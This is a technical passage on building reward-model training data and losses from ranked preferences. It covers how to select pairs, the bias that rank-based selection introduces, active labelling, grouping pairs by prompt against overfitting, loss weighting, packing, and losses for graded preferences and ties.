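A developer with nine ranked responses can train on only some of the 36 pairs. Choosing pairs at random keeps easy and hard ones in their natural proportions. If all the responses come from one model, many of the pairs will be near-ties.

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the most reliable labels. But the two usually differ in many ways, so a scorer can rank them correctly using whichever cue is easiest to learn. In an example from Kompatscher and colleagues, a robot learning to walk would learn to stand still if the only comparisons showed that standing beats lying on the ground. The robot also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still.

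Pairing neighbours in the ranking trains the scorer on small differences, but the labels are less reliable. If the true scores differ by 0.2, a Bradley–Terry judge picks the better response only 55% of the time. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) reports simulations in which the true order was harder to recover when the two observed ranks were closer together, and hardest when they were neighbours.

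This suggests choosing pairs with a moderate gap in score, which He and colleagues tested. They had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on sets of 30,000 pairs. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 produced an average benchmark score 1.29 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those with a gap of 4 or more.

Wide gaps may not be the only reason for the second difference. On this scale, a gap of at least 4 means that the rejected response scored 5 or less, so those pairs also contained worse writing. In a separate test with similar gaps throughout, pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. When the experimenters improved a 14,000-pair dataset step by step, restricting the gap added 0.45 points, and then requiring higher scores added 1.36.

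The preference for high-quality pairs may be partly specific to DPO, where the model being trained has to write the responses and benefits from good examples. A scorer only has to judge responses, and if it never sees poor ones in training, it may score them wrongly later. Reinforcement learning can produce strange text that a scorer ought to reject. It therefore seems safer to train a scorer mostly on pairs with moderate gaps and include some easy pairs.

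He and colleagues also selected prompts by sampling responses from five models and keeping prompts where the variance of the scores was at most 1.5. Using these prompts instead of higher-variance ones raised results on two chat benchmarks by 3.7 and 4.6 points. This limit is compatible with preferring pairs whose scores differ by 2 or 3. At a variance of 1.5, the difference between two random responses' scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so such pairs are still fairly common.

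### How choosing by rank distorts the scores

Keeping only certain ranks can also bias the estimated gaps, because the same judgement determines both which pairs enter the dataset and which response wins. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues call this kind of selection rank-dependent coarsening.

Their example has three items with strengths 14, 5 and 1. Judges rank them by the Plackett–Luce model, picking the first item with probability proportional to its strength, then the second from the remaining two in the same way. The first two columns of win rates below are from their example, and the last applies the same model to the other common shortcut.

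| Stronger item against weaker | Random pairs | Top two only | Best and worst only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 against 5 | 0.737 | 0.714 | 0.875 |
| 14 against 1 | 0.933 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| 5 against 1 | 0.833 | 0.559 | 0.864 |

The weakest item reaches the top two only when a judge likes it unusually well. A dataset of top-two pairs therefore leaves out most of its defeats, and the item looks almost as good as the middle one. Keeping only the best and worst items exaggerates the differences. The true score gap between the strongest and weakest items is log 14, or 2.64, but top-two pairs give an estimate of 1.15 and best-and-worst pairs give 3.79. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry model with the wrong strengths reproduces the distorted win rates exactly, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right.

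In a reward-model dataset, each response usually appears in only one ranking, so the bias would affect kinds of response rather than individual ones. Suppose a style is usually mediocre but occasionally delights a labeller. Under top-two selection, the scorer would be trained mostly on the examples of that style that labellers liked.

The order of the three items is right in every column. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that no choice of ranks reverses a pairwise preference if judges follow the Plackett–Luce model. Best-of-n selection may therefore be largely unaffected. The bias matters more to anyone who averages scores or interprets the gap between them as a probability.

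The proof doesn't extend to every pattern of disagreement. Suppose 80% of judges rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 20% put A last. If the developer keeps only the second- and third-place responses from each ranking, A is dropped from the 80% of rankings it won and loses every recorded comparison that includes it.

Choosing the ranks at random removes the bias. When the researchers kept one pair from each of 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, random pairs gave better estimates than pairs from fixed ranks. Another solution is to choose pairs using one source of information, such as an existing scorer, and then label each pair with a fresh judgement. A developer can then select pairs with moderate gaps without letting the final label influence the choice.

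### Letting the current scorer choose

In active selection, the developer repeatedly labels a batch of pairs, trains a scorer on the labels, and uses the scorer to choose the next batch. The difficulty is deciding what makes a pair worth labelling.

In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, each round began with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each, making 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs. A selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 of them for the gold scorer to label. One rule took the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, and another took those with the widest predicted gaps. The most successful approach, D-optimal design, selects pairs as a batch to make the determinant of their summed information matrices large. The determinant is large only if the pairs cover many different directions in the scorer's features, so it is small for a batch of a hundred near-copies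 of one informative pair.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including random choice, on two datasets with five runs in each setting. They measured how well the scorer ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did better than the other six rules, several of which gave unstable results from run to run. The two best rules also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

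Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design still spends labels on questions that the scorer can already answer. Imagine three pairs with these estimated gaps:

- 2.0, give or take 1.5
- 0.2, give or take 0.6
- 0.1, give or take 0.15

The first estimate is the least certain, but its whole range is above zero, so it already shows which response is better. The third is closest to a tie, but a little more information would settle it. The greedy rule subtracts the size of each gap from its uncertainty, which gives −0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. It then selects the pair with the highest value, the second, for comparison.

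The saving can be large in theory. Suppose there are d pairs, and labels for one pair give no information about the others. One pair has a small true gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. To order every pair correctly, a rule that only reduces uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200. This example is deliberately favourable, since real pairs share features. It also assumes that the developer can collect many independent labels for the same pair.

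On real human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the greedy rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs with 50 labels per batch. Zhao and Jun also used the scorers to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and graded the choices with two existing reward models. The greedy rule did better at all three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero, and its advantage over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

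Labeling only near-ties is a poor strategy. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 100 pairs in which the 40 hardest all depended on the same extra feature. A rule that always picked the pair closest to a tie used its labels on those 40 and gave little information about the rest. It did much worse than the other methods, including random choice, at identifying the better response in each pair. The best formula differs between the two studies, but in both it favors pairs with uncertain outcomes and varied content.

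Both teams kept the language model's representation of the text fixed and trained only a small scorer on top, which makes these calculations manageable. Retraining the whole model changes the features after every batch, which might also change how the rules rank. The guarantee for Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm also requires a second set of labels on all the chosen pairs, because the proof doesn't allow earlier answers to influence which pairs enter the final fit.

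Collecting fewer labels doesn't always save money. *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (2023) examines active selection for search models, where annotators may have to read many passages to find a relevant one. One method, which picks examples on which several models disagree, cost nearly $200,000 more than random selection for 50,000 training samples in one comparison. In another, active methods saved at most $15,000. Preference labelling avoids that expense, since nearly every pair produces an answer, but a round in Shen and colleagues' set-up requires 5,000 responses for as few as 125 labels. The extra computation is worthwhile when experts provide the labels, but much less so when another language model provides them for a fraction of a cent each.

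### Whose responses to compare

No rule for selecting pairs can make up for a pool of unsuitable responses. If the training pairs come from older or weaker models, the reward model may learn to catch blatant errors but then have to judge a model whose errors are subtle. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the responses of the model being trained gradually become less like the ones people labelled. Shen and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which labelling new responses during training was more efficient. The robot study also did this, generating new videos after each three-minute round of feedback.

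There is little recent controlled evidence, and the clearest test again uses DPO. He and colleagues collected four responses per prompt from the model they were training and four from other models, then built datasets with the same distribution of score gaps. Pairing one response from the trained model with one from another model worked best, beating pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points and pairs from the trained model alone by 2.56.

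Which source won mattered even more. With the same half-and-half mixture, the average on three benchmarks was 29.39 when either source could win, 23.37 when the trained model's response was always preferred, and 15.88 when it was always rejected. The lowest figure is partly due to DPO, which directly makes the model less likely to write its own rejected responses. A scorer doesn't have that problem. But He and colleagues also suspect that the model learned superficial signs of where a response came from, and a scorer could do the same. If GPT-4o always beats a small model in the training data, a scorer can get every pair right by recognising GPT-4o's style.

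*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 150,000 prompts with three ranked responses each. Where an open dataset supplied only two responses, the developers generated the third with GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. This prevents the reward model from identifying the winner by any one model's style, though it could still learn what strong models have in common if the new response usually wins.

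A reasonable plan is to take most responses from the model that the reward model will score, add some from other models, and collect more when the model being scored changes substantially. Before training, the developer should count how often each source's responses win. If one source wins 95% of its comparisons, the dataset needs more pairs in which both responses come from that source, or more pairs in which its response loses.

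## Putting comparisons into training batches

Ranking nine responses to each of 1,000 prompts produces 36,000 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one long list and trained InstructGPT's reward model on a few dozen at a time, it overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so that those pairs always contribute to the same weight update.

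### Why shuffled pairs overfit

The pairwise loss is a sum over the same pairs in either arrangement, but the arrangements differ in when the weights change. At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples using the current weights, then updates the weights once.

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the scorer initially gives all four the same score. It therefore predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. A wins three pairs, so after averaging over the six pairs, the push on its score is 3 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.25. B wins two and loses one, so its push is 0.083. C gets −0.083 and D gets −0.25. If one batch holds all six pairs, these pushes produce a single update, and the four responses don't appear again during that epoch (one pass through the data).

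If the developer shuffles the pairs, A's three wins usually fall in three different batches. The first update raises A's score, perhaps partly by attaching a high score to an odd phrase that no other response contains. The next two batches include the same text, so each can strengthen that association. With nine responses, the best one gets eight updates that raise its score. In general, each of K responses takes part in K − 1 updates per epoch, which resembles training on it for K − 1 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models tended to overfit after one epoch, and they attribute the failure of shuffling to the same overfitting within a single epoch.

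The analogy isn't exact, because each pair compares the response with a different one. With a small enough learning rate, eight successive updates would also change the weights by almost the same amount and in the same direction as one update on all eight pairs together, but real steps are larger than that. InstructGPT's developers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that the size of a step depends little on the gradient's overall size. Eight updates can therefore move the weights several times as far as one combined update.

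### How strong the evidence is

Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" from grouping, but they give no table. They describe the shuffled run only in passing, so it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Their 33,000 training prompts, in batches of 64 prompts, make 516 updates. With nine responses per prompt and batches of 64 shuffled pairs, there would be about 18,600 updates. Grouping may have helped partly by reducing the number of updates. It also changed how much each prompt counted, because their grouped loss divides by the number of pairs.

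*HRLAIF* (2024), which describes training with feedback from AI judges, also reports that a reward model overfitted easily on randomly shuffled pairs, and its developers switched to grouping by prompt. The paper doesn't give figures for the comparison either. A better test would compare grouped and shuffled batches with the same number of pairs and the same weight on each pair, but no one seems to have published one.

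Some developers see reusing responses as an advantage. *SemOPT* (2026) trains a scorer to judge whether a program matches the description of an optimisation problem. The paper pairs correct programs with several incorrect ones and describes this as expanding the effective training set. Three correct and five incorrect programs make 15 pairs, but those pairs contain only eight texts and depend on eight labels. If the 15 pairs go into different batches, each correct program is used in five updates. The extra contrasts may still be useful, but they do not replace new programs.

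### Whether a second epoch does harm

If repeated responses cause overfitting, a second epoch should do so even when the pairs are grouped. This happened with InstructGPT, where training for several epochs quickly and visibly worsened the validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Some reward models overfit within the first epoch. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), the researchers stopped training their reward model after half an epoch in the first round and 0.8 of an epoch in the second because it then began to overfit.

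Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain this with a small example in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. Three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options, but only one between the first and third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the third option wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third option's estimated score rises, so full training puts that score infinitely far above the first option's.

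Most pairs in a preference dataset likewise have only one judgement, so further epochs can keep widening the gaps between their scores. Zhu and colleagues propose to counter this by gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities. Their example exaggerates the problem because it gives each option a separate score, whereas a network computes all its scores with shared weights. But it does show that grouping alone can't prevent overfitting, because grouping changes the order in which training uses the pairs, and with enough epochs the loss would favour the same extreme gaps.

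More recent findings conflict. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes high memorisation and a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model was trained on the same data a second time. The developers instead trained in two stages on different data, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples for one epoch and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

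Other developers found no such collapse. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models and trains many of them, with different base models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs. For eight of the 18 combinations of base model and training data, the best model had trained for two epochs. Reward models trained for several epochs didn't inherently give worse results when used in reinforcement learning. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, got its best results on human-labelled data with two epochs.

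Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. If a scorer gets a test pair wrong by 0.5, the loss is 0.97. If another epoch widens that mistake to 3, the loss rises to 3.05 and accuracy stays the same. Scorers can therefore become overconfident without getting worse at best-of-n selection. This can't explain Command A's result if its accuracy collapsed too. The peak learning rate in its first stage was eight times the rate used for *Cheems*, which might have contributed, though the models and data also differed.

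One epoch is still a sensible starting point. A developer who tries a second should measure both accuracy and loss on prompts that the scorer hasn't seen (see "Checking the scorer and finding grouping faults").

### The cost of scoring each response

Grouping also saves computation. Scoring a response takes a forward pass over the prompt and the response. A program that handles each pair separately runs two forward passes per pair, even if it has already scored both responses in other pairs. Handling the group together lets it score each response once and then subtract the scores for each pair.

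InstructGPT's batches held 64 prompts with up to nine responses each:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the batch | 64 × 36 | 2,304 |
| Forward passes, each response scored once | 64 × 9 | 576 |
| Forward passes, each pair run separately | 2,304 × 2 | 4,608 |

For a prompt with K responses, grouping reduces the number of forward passes from K(K − 1) to K. Nine responses therefore need one eighth as many passes, and four responses need four passes instead of 12. Two responses give only one comparison, so grouping saves no passes and neither response repeats within an epoch.

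The saving in computation is separate from the protection against overfitting. If a program put all 36 pairs into one batch but ran each pair separately, it would waste computation, yet each response would still take part in only one update.

Even when a batch contains 64 prompts, each term in the loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Batching therefore doesn't compare the prompts with each other or put their scores on a common scale.

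### How much each prompt counts

Group sizes often vary. If the loss adds up all the pairs in a batch, a prompt with nine responses contributes 36 terms and a prompt with four contributes six, so the larger group counts six times as much. Shuffling the pairs has the same effect over a whole epoch, because every pair gets the same weight.

Ouyang and colleagues divide each prompt's sum by its number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. This gives every prompt the same total weight, however many responses it has. Dividing by K − 1 instead would make a prompt's weight proportional to its number of responses.

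| What gets equal weight | Divide the prompt's sum by | Weight of nine responses relative to four |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | K(K − 1)/2 | 1 |
| Each response | K − 1 | 2.25 |
| Each pair | 1 | 6 |

Giving each prompt equal weight keeps the mix of topics in training the same as in the list of prompts. If the developer collected more responses to coding questions, coding won't get extra weight. The drawback is that a prompt with one pair counts as much as a prompt with 36 pairs, so one careless label on the first can have as much influence as all the labels on the second.

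Giving each pair equal weight treats every judgement as independent evidence, but judgements taken from the same ranking are rarely independent. Under the correlation formula in "How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair", nine responses are worth 1.5 times as much as four when the correlation is 0.2. This ratio is closer to equal weight per prompt than to equal weight per response or per pair. Equal weight per response would be right at a correlation of about 0.08, and equal weight per pair would be right only at zero.

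Equal weight per prompt is therefore a reasonable default when group sizes vary moderately. If some prompts have one pair and others have dozens, weighting by response is a sensible compromise. When every prompt has the same number of responses and the labeller has ranked them all, the three rules differ only by a constant factor, which Adam largely cancels.

### The training procedure

The steps below give each prompt equal weight. They also handle groups of different sizes and rankings that leave some pairs undecided.

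```
shuffle the prompts, not the pairs
for each batch of prompts:
    drop prompts that have no decided pair
    B = number of prompts left in the batch
    set the stored gradient to zero
    for each prompt x left in the batch:
        P = list of decided pairs (winner, loser), without ties
        for each response y that appears in P:
            s[y] = r(x, y)              # one forward pass per response
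        total = sum of -log σ(s[winner] - s[loser]) over P
        loss = total / (number of pairs in P)
        add the gradient of loss / B to the stored gradient
    update the weights once
```

Partial rankings need no special loss, since P contains fewer pairs. InstructGPT's labellers could give two responses the same rank, and the developers dropped those ties. The pseudocode divides by the number of pairs used, so a prompt with many ties still has the same weight as any other prompt.

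*Cheems* produced partial rankings because some of its labels contradicted each other. It collected more than five responses per prompt on average and had GPT-4o compare every pair. These comparisons sometimes formed cycles, so an algorithm merged the responses in each cycle into one rank. A scorer trained on human labels helped filter out bad comparisons. On the project's benchmark prompts, about 20–22% of human judgements and 26–32% of GPT-4o's conflicted with the final rankings. Turning such a ranking into a complete order would mean inventing labels for pairs that the judges hadn't settled.

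The pseudocode processes one prompt at a time but updates the weights only at the end of the batch. This is gradient accumulation, a standard way to train with batches too large for memory. It follows the single-update rule because every gradient in the batch is computed with the same weights.

Averaging the loss within each part of a batch, then averaging the results, gives prompts unequal weight when the parts differ in size. If a program splits four prompts into one part with a single prompt and another with three, the single prompt gets half the total weight instead of a quarter. Dividing the summed loss by the number of prompts in the whole batch avoids this. The same mistake can occur when several processors each average over their own share of the batch.

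### Groups that don't fit in memory

Training needs more memory than scoring because the program has to keep intermediate values from each forward pass until it has computed the gradient. Nine long responses may not fit on one processor together. *Cheems* fills batches greedily. If all the responses to a prompt fit in the current batch, they go in together. Otherwise, as many as fit go in, and the rest go into later batches.

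Each response appears in only one batch, but the method skips every comparison between responses in different batches. If nine responses split into five and four, 10 + 6 = 16 of the 36 pairs remain. If they split into eight and one, 28 pairs remain, but the response left alone has no comparisons and contributes nothing to the loss. Splitting a prompt's responses also doubles the prompt's weight if each part counts as a full prompt, so the developer should divide each part's summed loss by the total number of pairs that remain across both parts. The project's developers didn't test the greedy rule against other ways of batching, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

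The program can keep all 36 pairs if it does more computation. The loss depends on the weights only through the nine scores, so its gradient is a sum over the nine responses. Each term is the derivative of the loss with respect to one score, multiplied by the gradient of that score. The program first scores all nine responses without storing intermediate values, and computes the nine derivatives. It then runs the responses again, one at a time, and multiplies each score's gradient by the matching derivative. Finally, it adds up the results and updates the weights once.

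This takes two forward passes per response, or 1,152 for InstructGPT's largest possible batch, which is still a quarter of the number needed to run every pair separately. Both passes must give a response the same score, so the program has to turn off dropout (which randomly disables parts of the network during training) or use the same random choices in both passes.

### Packing texts together

Texts in a batch usually differ in length, and a simple program pads the short ones with filler to match the longest. Packing reduces the filler by joining several texts into one long row. An attention mask keeps unrelated texts in the row from affecting one another by limiting which parts of the row the network can use when it processes each word.

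Command A's developers packed several preference pairs into each row, aiming to fill 75% of it. They also kept the number of samples per row as even as possible, so that each sample would contribute equally to the loss. If a program averages the loss within rows and then across rows, a pair in a row of two counts twice as much as a pair in a row of four. Packing can therefore change how much each pair counts by accident, as gradient accumulation can.

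Ordinary packing still repeats the prompt for every response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts the prompt in the row once, followed by all K responses. Each response can attend to the prompt but not to the other responses, and its position numbers start just after the prompt. The results are the same as if the network had processed each prompt-response pair separately.

On three datasets of pairs, this cut peak memory by 20–37% and, at the same batch size, training time by 20–22%. The paper's headline figure, a time reduction of at least 37%, is also based on the assumption that the developer uses the spare memory for larger batches and that speed rises in proportion. In a larger test, Cho trained a 72-billion-parameter model with DPO. Preference packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast, grouping examples of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast, and using both made it 3.22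 times as fast.

The method works best when prompts are long and responses are short. Cho assumes that attention computation grows with the square of the row's length. Under that assumption, packing K equally long responses saves attention computation only if each is shorter than the prompt's length divided by √K. With nine responses to a 900-word prompt, each would have to be under 300 words. Cho warns that training could take more computation for reasoning models, whose responses are often very long. A program that skips the masked parts of the calculation would avoid most of this extra computation, because it would never compute attention between two responses.

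### What open libraries do by default

Four open training libraries build their reward-model training around single pairs of responses. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the guide to the trainer in its TRL library, describes examples with one preferred and one rejected response. By default, the trainer draws them in random order, puts eight on each processor and runs for three epochs. The example command in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* also trains on single pairs, with packing, a batch size of 256 and one epoch. ModelScope offers a trainer that takes a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. The data format in NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* gives each response a numbered rank, but reward-model training currently supports only two responses per example.

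These defaults suit the available data. Cho notes that almost all open preference datasets consist of pairs, and with two responses per prompt there is nothing to group. Problems start when a developer converts longer rankings to the library's format. A ranking of nine responses becomes 36 rows, and each response appears in eight of them. Three epochs with Hugging Face's default settings would use each response in about 24 updates.

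The best solution is to write a custom data loader and loss that follow the procedure above. A simpler one is to divide each ranking into pairs that share no responses, so that each response appears at most once per epoch. Nine responses make four such pairs, with one response left over. This discards 32 of the 36 comparisons, but much of their information overlaps, and the developer can draw a different set of pairs for a second epoch. The prompt still appears in four rows, which might cause some overfitting. Before using any of these libraries, a developer should count how many rows contain each response, since a file with 36,000 rows may hold only 9,000 different responses.

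## Pairwise losses, strength of preference and ties

The loss determines how strongly each comparison changes the scores. The logistic loss in "How a scorer learns quality from comparisons" uses only the direction of a preference, but judges often provide more information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose annotators chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for each pair. Other datasets let judges call a pair a tie. Pairwise losses handle these labels differently, so the meaning of a gap between two scores after training depends on the loss.

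### Five losses at the same gaps

Let z be the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, and let q be the probability that a random judge would prefer the first response. The strength of the preference, m, runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The last four columns give the push on each score at four values of z. A positive push widens the gap between the scores, and a negative push narrows it.

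| Loss | Formula | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(z) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic with a margin, m = 3 | −log σ(z − m) | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.119 |
| Scaled logistic, m = 3 | −m log σ(z) | 2.642 | 1.500 | 0.358 | 0.020 |
| Soft label, q = 0.75 | −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z) | 0.631 | 0.250 | −0.131 | −0.243 |

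The gradient of the hinge loss has a constant size until the gap between the two rewards reaches 1, and is zero after that. The gap it teaches doesn't reflect how strong the preference is, even when many judges label the same pair. The average hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1 whether 51 or 99 of 100 judges prefer A to B.

Meta introduced the margin in 2023 with its Llama 2 models. With it, a "much better" pair needs a score gap 3 points wider than an ungraded pair to reach the same loss. The developer chooses the margin's scale, and the gap no longer equals the log odds of a preference. If 70 of 100 judges call A much better and the other 30 call B much better, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, but the margin loss is lowest at 3.29, which under the logistic loss would mean that 96% prefer A.

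Scaling a pair's loss by m has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the data. Stronger preferences have more influence on training, but the loss doesn't require any particular gap between the two rewards. If two judges find A slightly better, with a weight of 1 each, and one finds B much better, with a weight of 3, B wins by three votes to two.

Only the soft label sets a specific target for the reward gap, log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.10 for q = 0.75. To use it, the developer has to convert each grade into a probability, but how strongly annotators prefer a response isn't the same as how many of them prefer it. The annotators in Wang and colleagues' dataset were told to prefer the shorter answer if two responses tied in every other respect. If they all followed that rule, they would all slightly prefer the shorter answer, and a label of 0.75 would be too low.

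*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Annotators may be poor at guessing such percentages. A developer can check by having new judges compare a few hundred graded pairs, and then set q for each grade to the rate at which they prefer the response originally graded better.

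### Why gaps keep growing

When labels are treated as certain, widening the gap z between the preferred and rejected scores always lowers the logistic loss. If training could adjust the two scores directly, one gradient step of size η would widen the gap by 2ησ(−z), or about 2ηe^(−z) once the gap is large. The gap then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps adds about 0.69 to the gap. A network can widen its gaps by enlarging its weights, but this also widens the gaps for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

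Soft labels stop this growth. For its high-quality data, *Command A* reports labels of 0.999 for gold-standard pairs and 0.5 for gold-standard ties, with labels for other pairs derived from the strength of human preferences or from several reward models. At a gap of 5, a label of 0.999 gives a push of 0.006, close to that of the ordinary loss, but the push turns negative once the gap exceeds 6.9. Limiting the gap doesn't prevent memorisation, though, and the same developers still avoided a second pass over the data.

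A penalty on the size of the scores also works. *Cheems* adds the average squared score to the logistic loss, which amounts to assuming that scores follow a Gaussian distribution around zero. The published formula gives this penalty a weight of 1. At that weight, training on a single pair whose scores can vary freely would stop at a gap of 0.67, so the scorer would assign a probability of only 66% to a preference labeled as certain. With a weight of 0.01, training would stop at a gap of 3.9.

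Unlike soft labels, the penalty also pulls each prompt's average score towards zero, because adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the logistic part of the loss. This doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, since one prompt's responses may all be better than another's.

### Whether grades improve the scorer

Graded labels should help because they are less noisy than binary ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues assume that the expected label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If that share is 0.8 and judges can answer only 0 or 1, the label has a variance of 0.16. If judges can also answer 0.5, then 60% of their answers could be 1 and the rest 0.5, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. If they can answer 0.75 as well, the variance can fall to 0.01.

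Training changes a score in proportion to q − σ(z), so noise in the label q directly affects the gradient. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels leave the expected loss unchanged and tighten a standard bound on overfitting. Their experiments compared binary labels, three-level labels, five-level labels and the exact probability, which real annotators couldn't supply. Scorers trained on finer labels were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

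The clearest test of different losses on the same human labels is by Wang and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 graded pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They also repeated the training from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings:

| Loss | Started from Llama | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
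| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling did best both times, but the evidence is modest. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, which gives each score a sampling error of roughly half a point, and the experimenters also used RewardBench results to choose among saved versions of each model. Starting from the ratings model helped the logistic loss as much as scaling did. When the experimenters built the three losses into DPO, the resulting chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the benchmark Arena Hard, and these differences are well within the margin of error.

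Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for why scaling works better. The first is that the margin loss penalises correct predictions, which might move the model away from a correct answer. For a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, against 0.94 with scaling. But the margin loss never pushes such a pair in the wrong direction, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs. The second explanation, which seems stronger, is that annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better, so scaling gives more weight to reliable labels.

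Few recent papers compare these losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the scaled loss because of the 2024 result. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a scorer should learn how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better, and adjusts the margin during training. No one seems to have tested all five losses on the same human labels.

### What dropping ties loses

Ties are common when responses come from similar models. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from Anthropic's data. A user wants help with a running routine, and both responses simply ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. Across ten reward models, the average gap between the two responses' rewards was 0.0027.

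Developers often drop tied pairs. Suppose judges compare 100 bulleted answers with plain ones, call 80 pairs ties, and prefer the bulleted answer in 15 and the plain one in five. Without the ties, bullets win 75% of the time, and the logistic loss is lowest when the bulleted answer's reward is 1.10 higher than the plain one's. Labeling each tie 0.5 counts it as half a win, so bullets win 55% and the gap falls to 0.20, which keeps the evidence from the ties that formatting hardly matters.

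Some of the pairs that developers discard aren't ties. Wang and colleagues excluded 22% of their pairs because the average preference rounded to zero, including pairs where two annotators found one response slightly better and a third found the other slightly better. A soft label of 2/3 would have recorded that two-to-one split. They also excluded the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement, and putting those back lowered accuracy from 93.7 to 92.7. That experiment didn't use soft labels, so it doesn't show whether a label closer to 0.5 would have made the disputed pairs useful.

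Liu, Pan and colleagues held the number of training examples fixed and found that replacing a certain proportion of decided pairs with ties improved the scorer. However, the ties between two off-topic answers in "Comparing responses to the same prompt or to different prompts" added little.

### Modelling ties

A developer can also treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model do this. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 requires a response to win by a clear enough amount. If z is now A's score minus B's,

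P(A wins) = σ(z − a) and P(B wins) = σ(−z − a),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model of 1970 makes the three outcomes proportional to

e^(r_A) for A, e^(r_B) for B, and δe^((r_A + r_B)/2) for a tie.

Training fits a or δ together with the scorer, and the loss is the negative log probability of the outcome the judge chose. When a and δ are zero, both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

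*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the probability of a win in the Rao–Kupper model follows the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by *a*. The model's loss for a win is therefore the margin loss with *m* = *a*. The full model also has a loss for ties, which draws the scores of tied responses together, while the margin loss only pushes scores apart.

The models differ in how quickly ties become rare as the reward gap grows, and in what happens if the developer ignores ties. In the table, a = log 2 and δ = 1, so equally good responses tie a third of the time under both models. The last two rows show the gap that a reward model would learn with the logistic loss if the true gap were 2.

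| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tie at a gap of 2 | 15% | 24% |
| Chance of a tie at a gap of 5 | 1% | 8% |
| Learned gap if the developer drops ties | 2.52 | 2.00 |
| Learned gap if the developer labels ties 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.31 |

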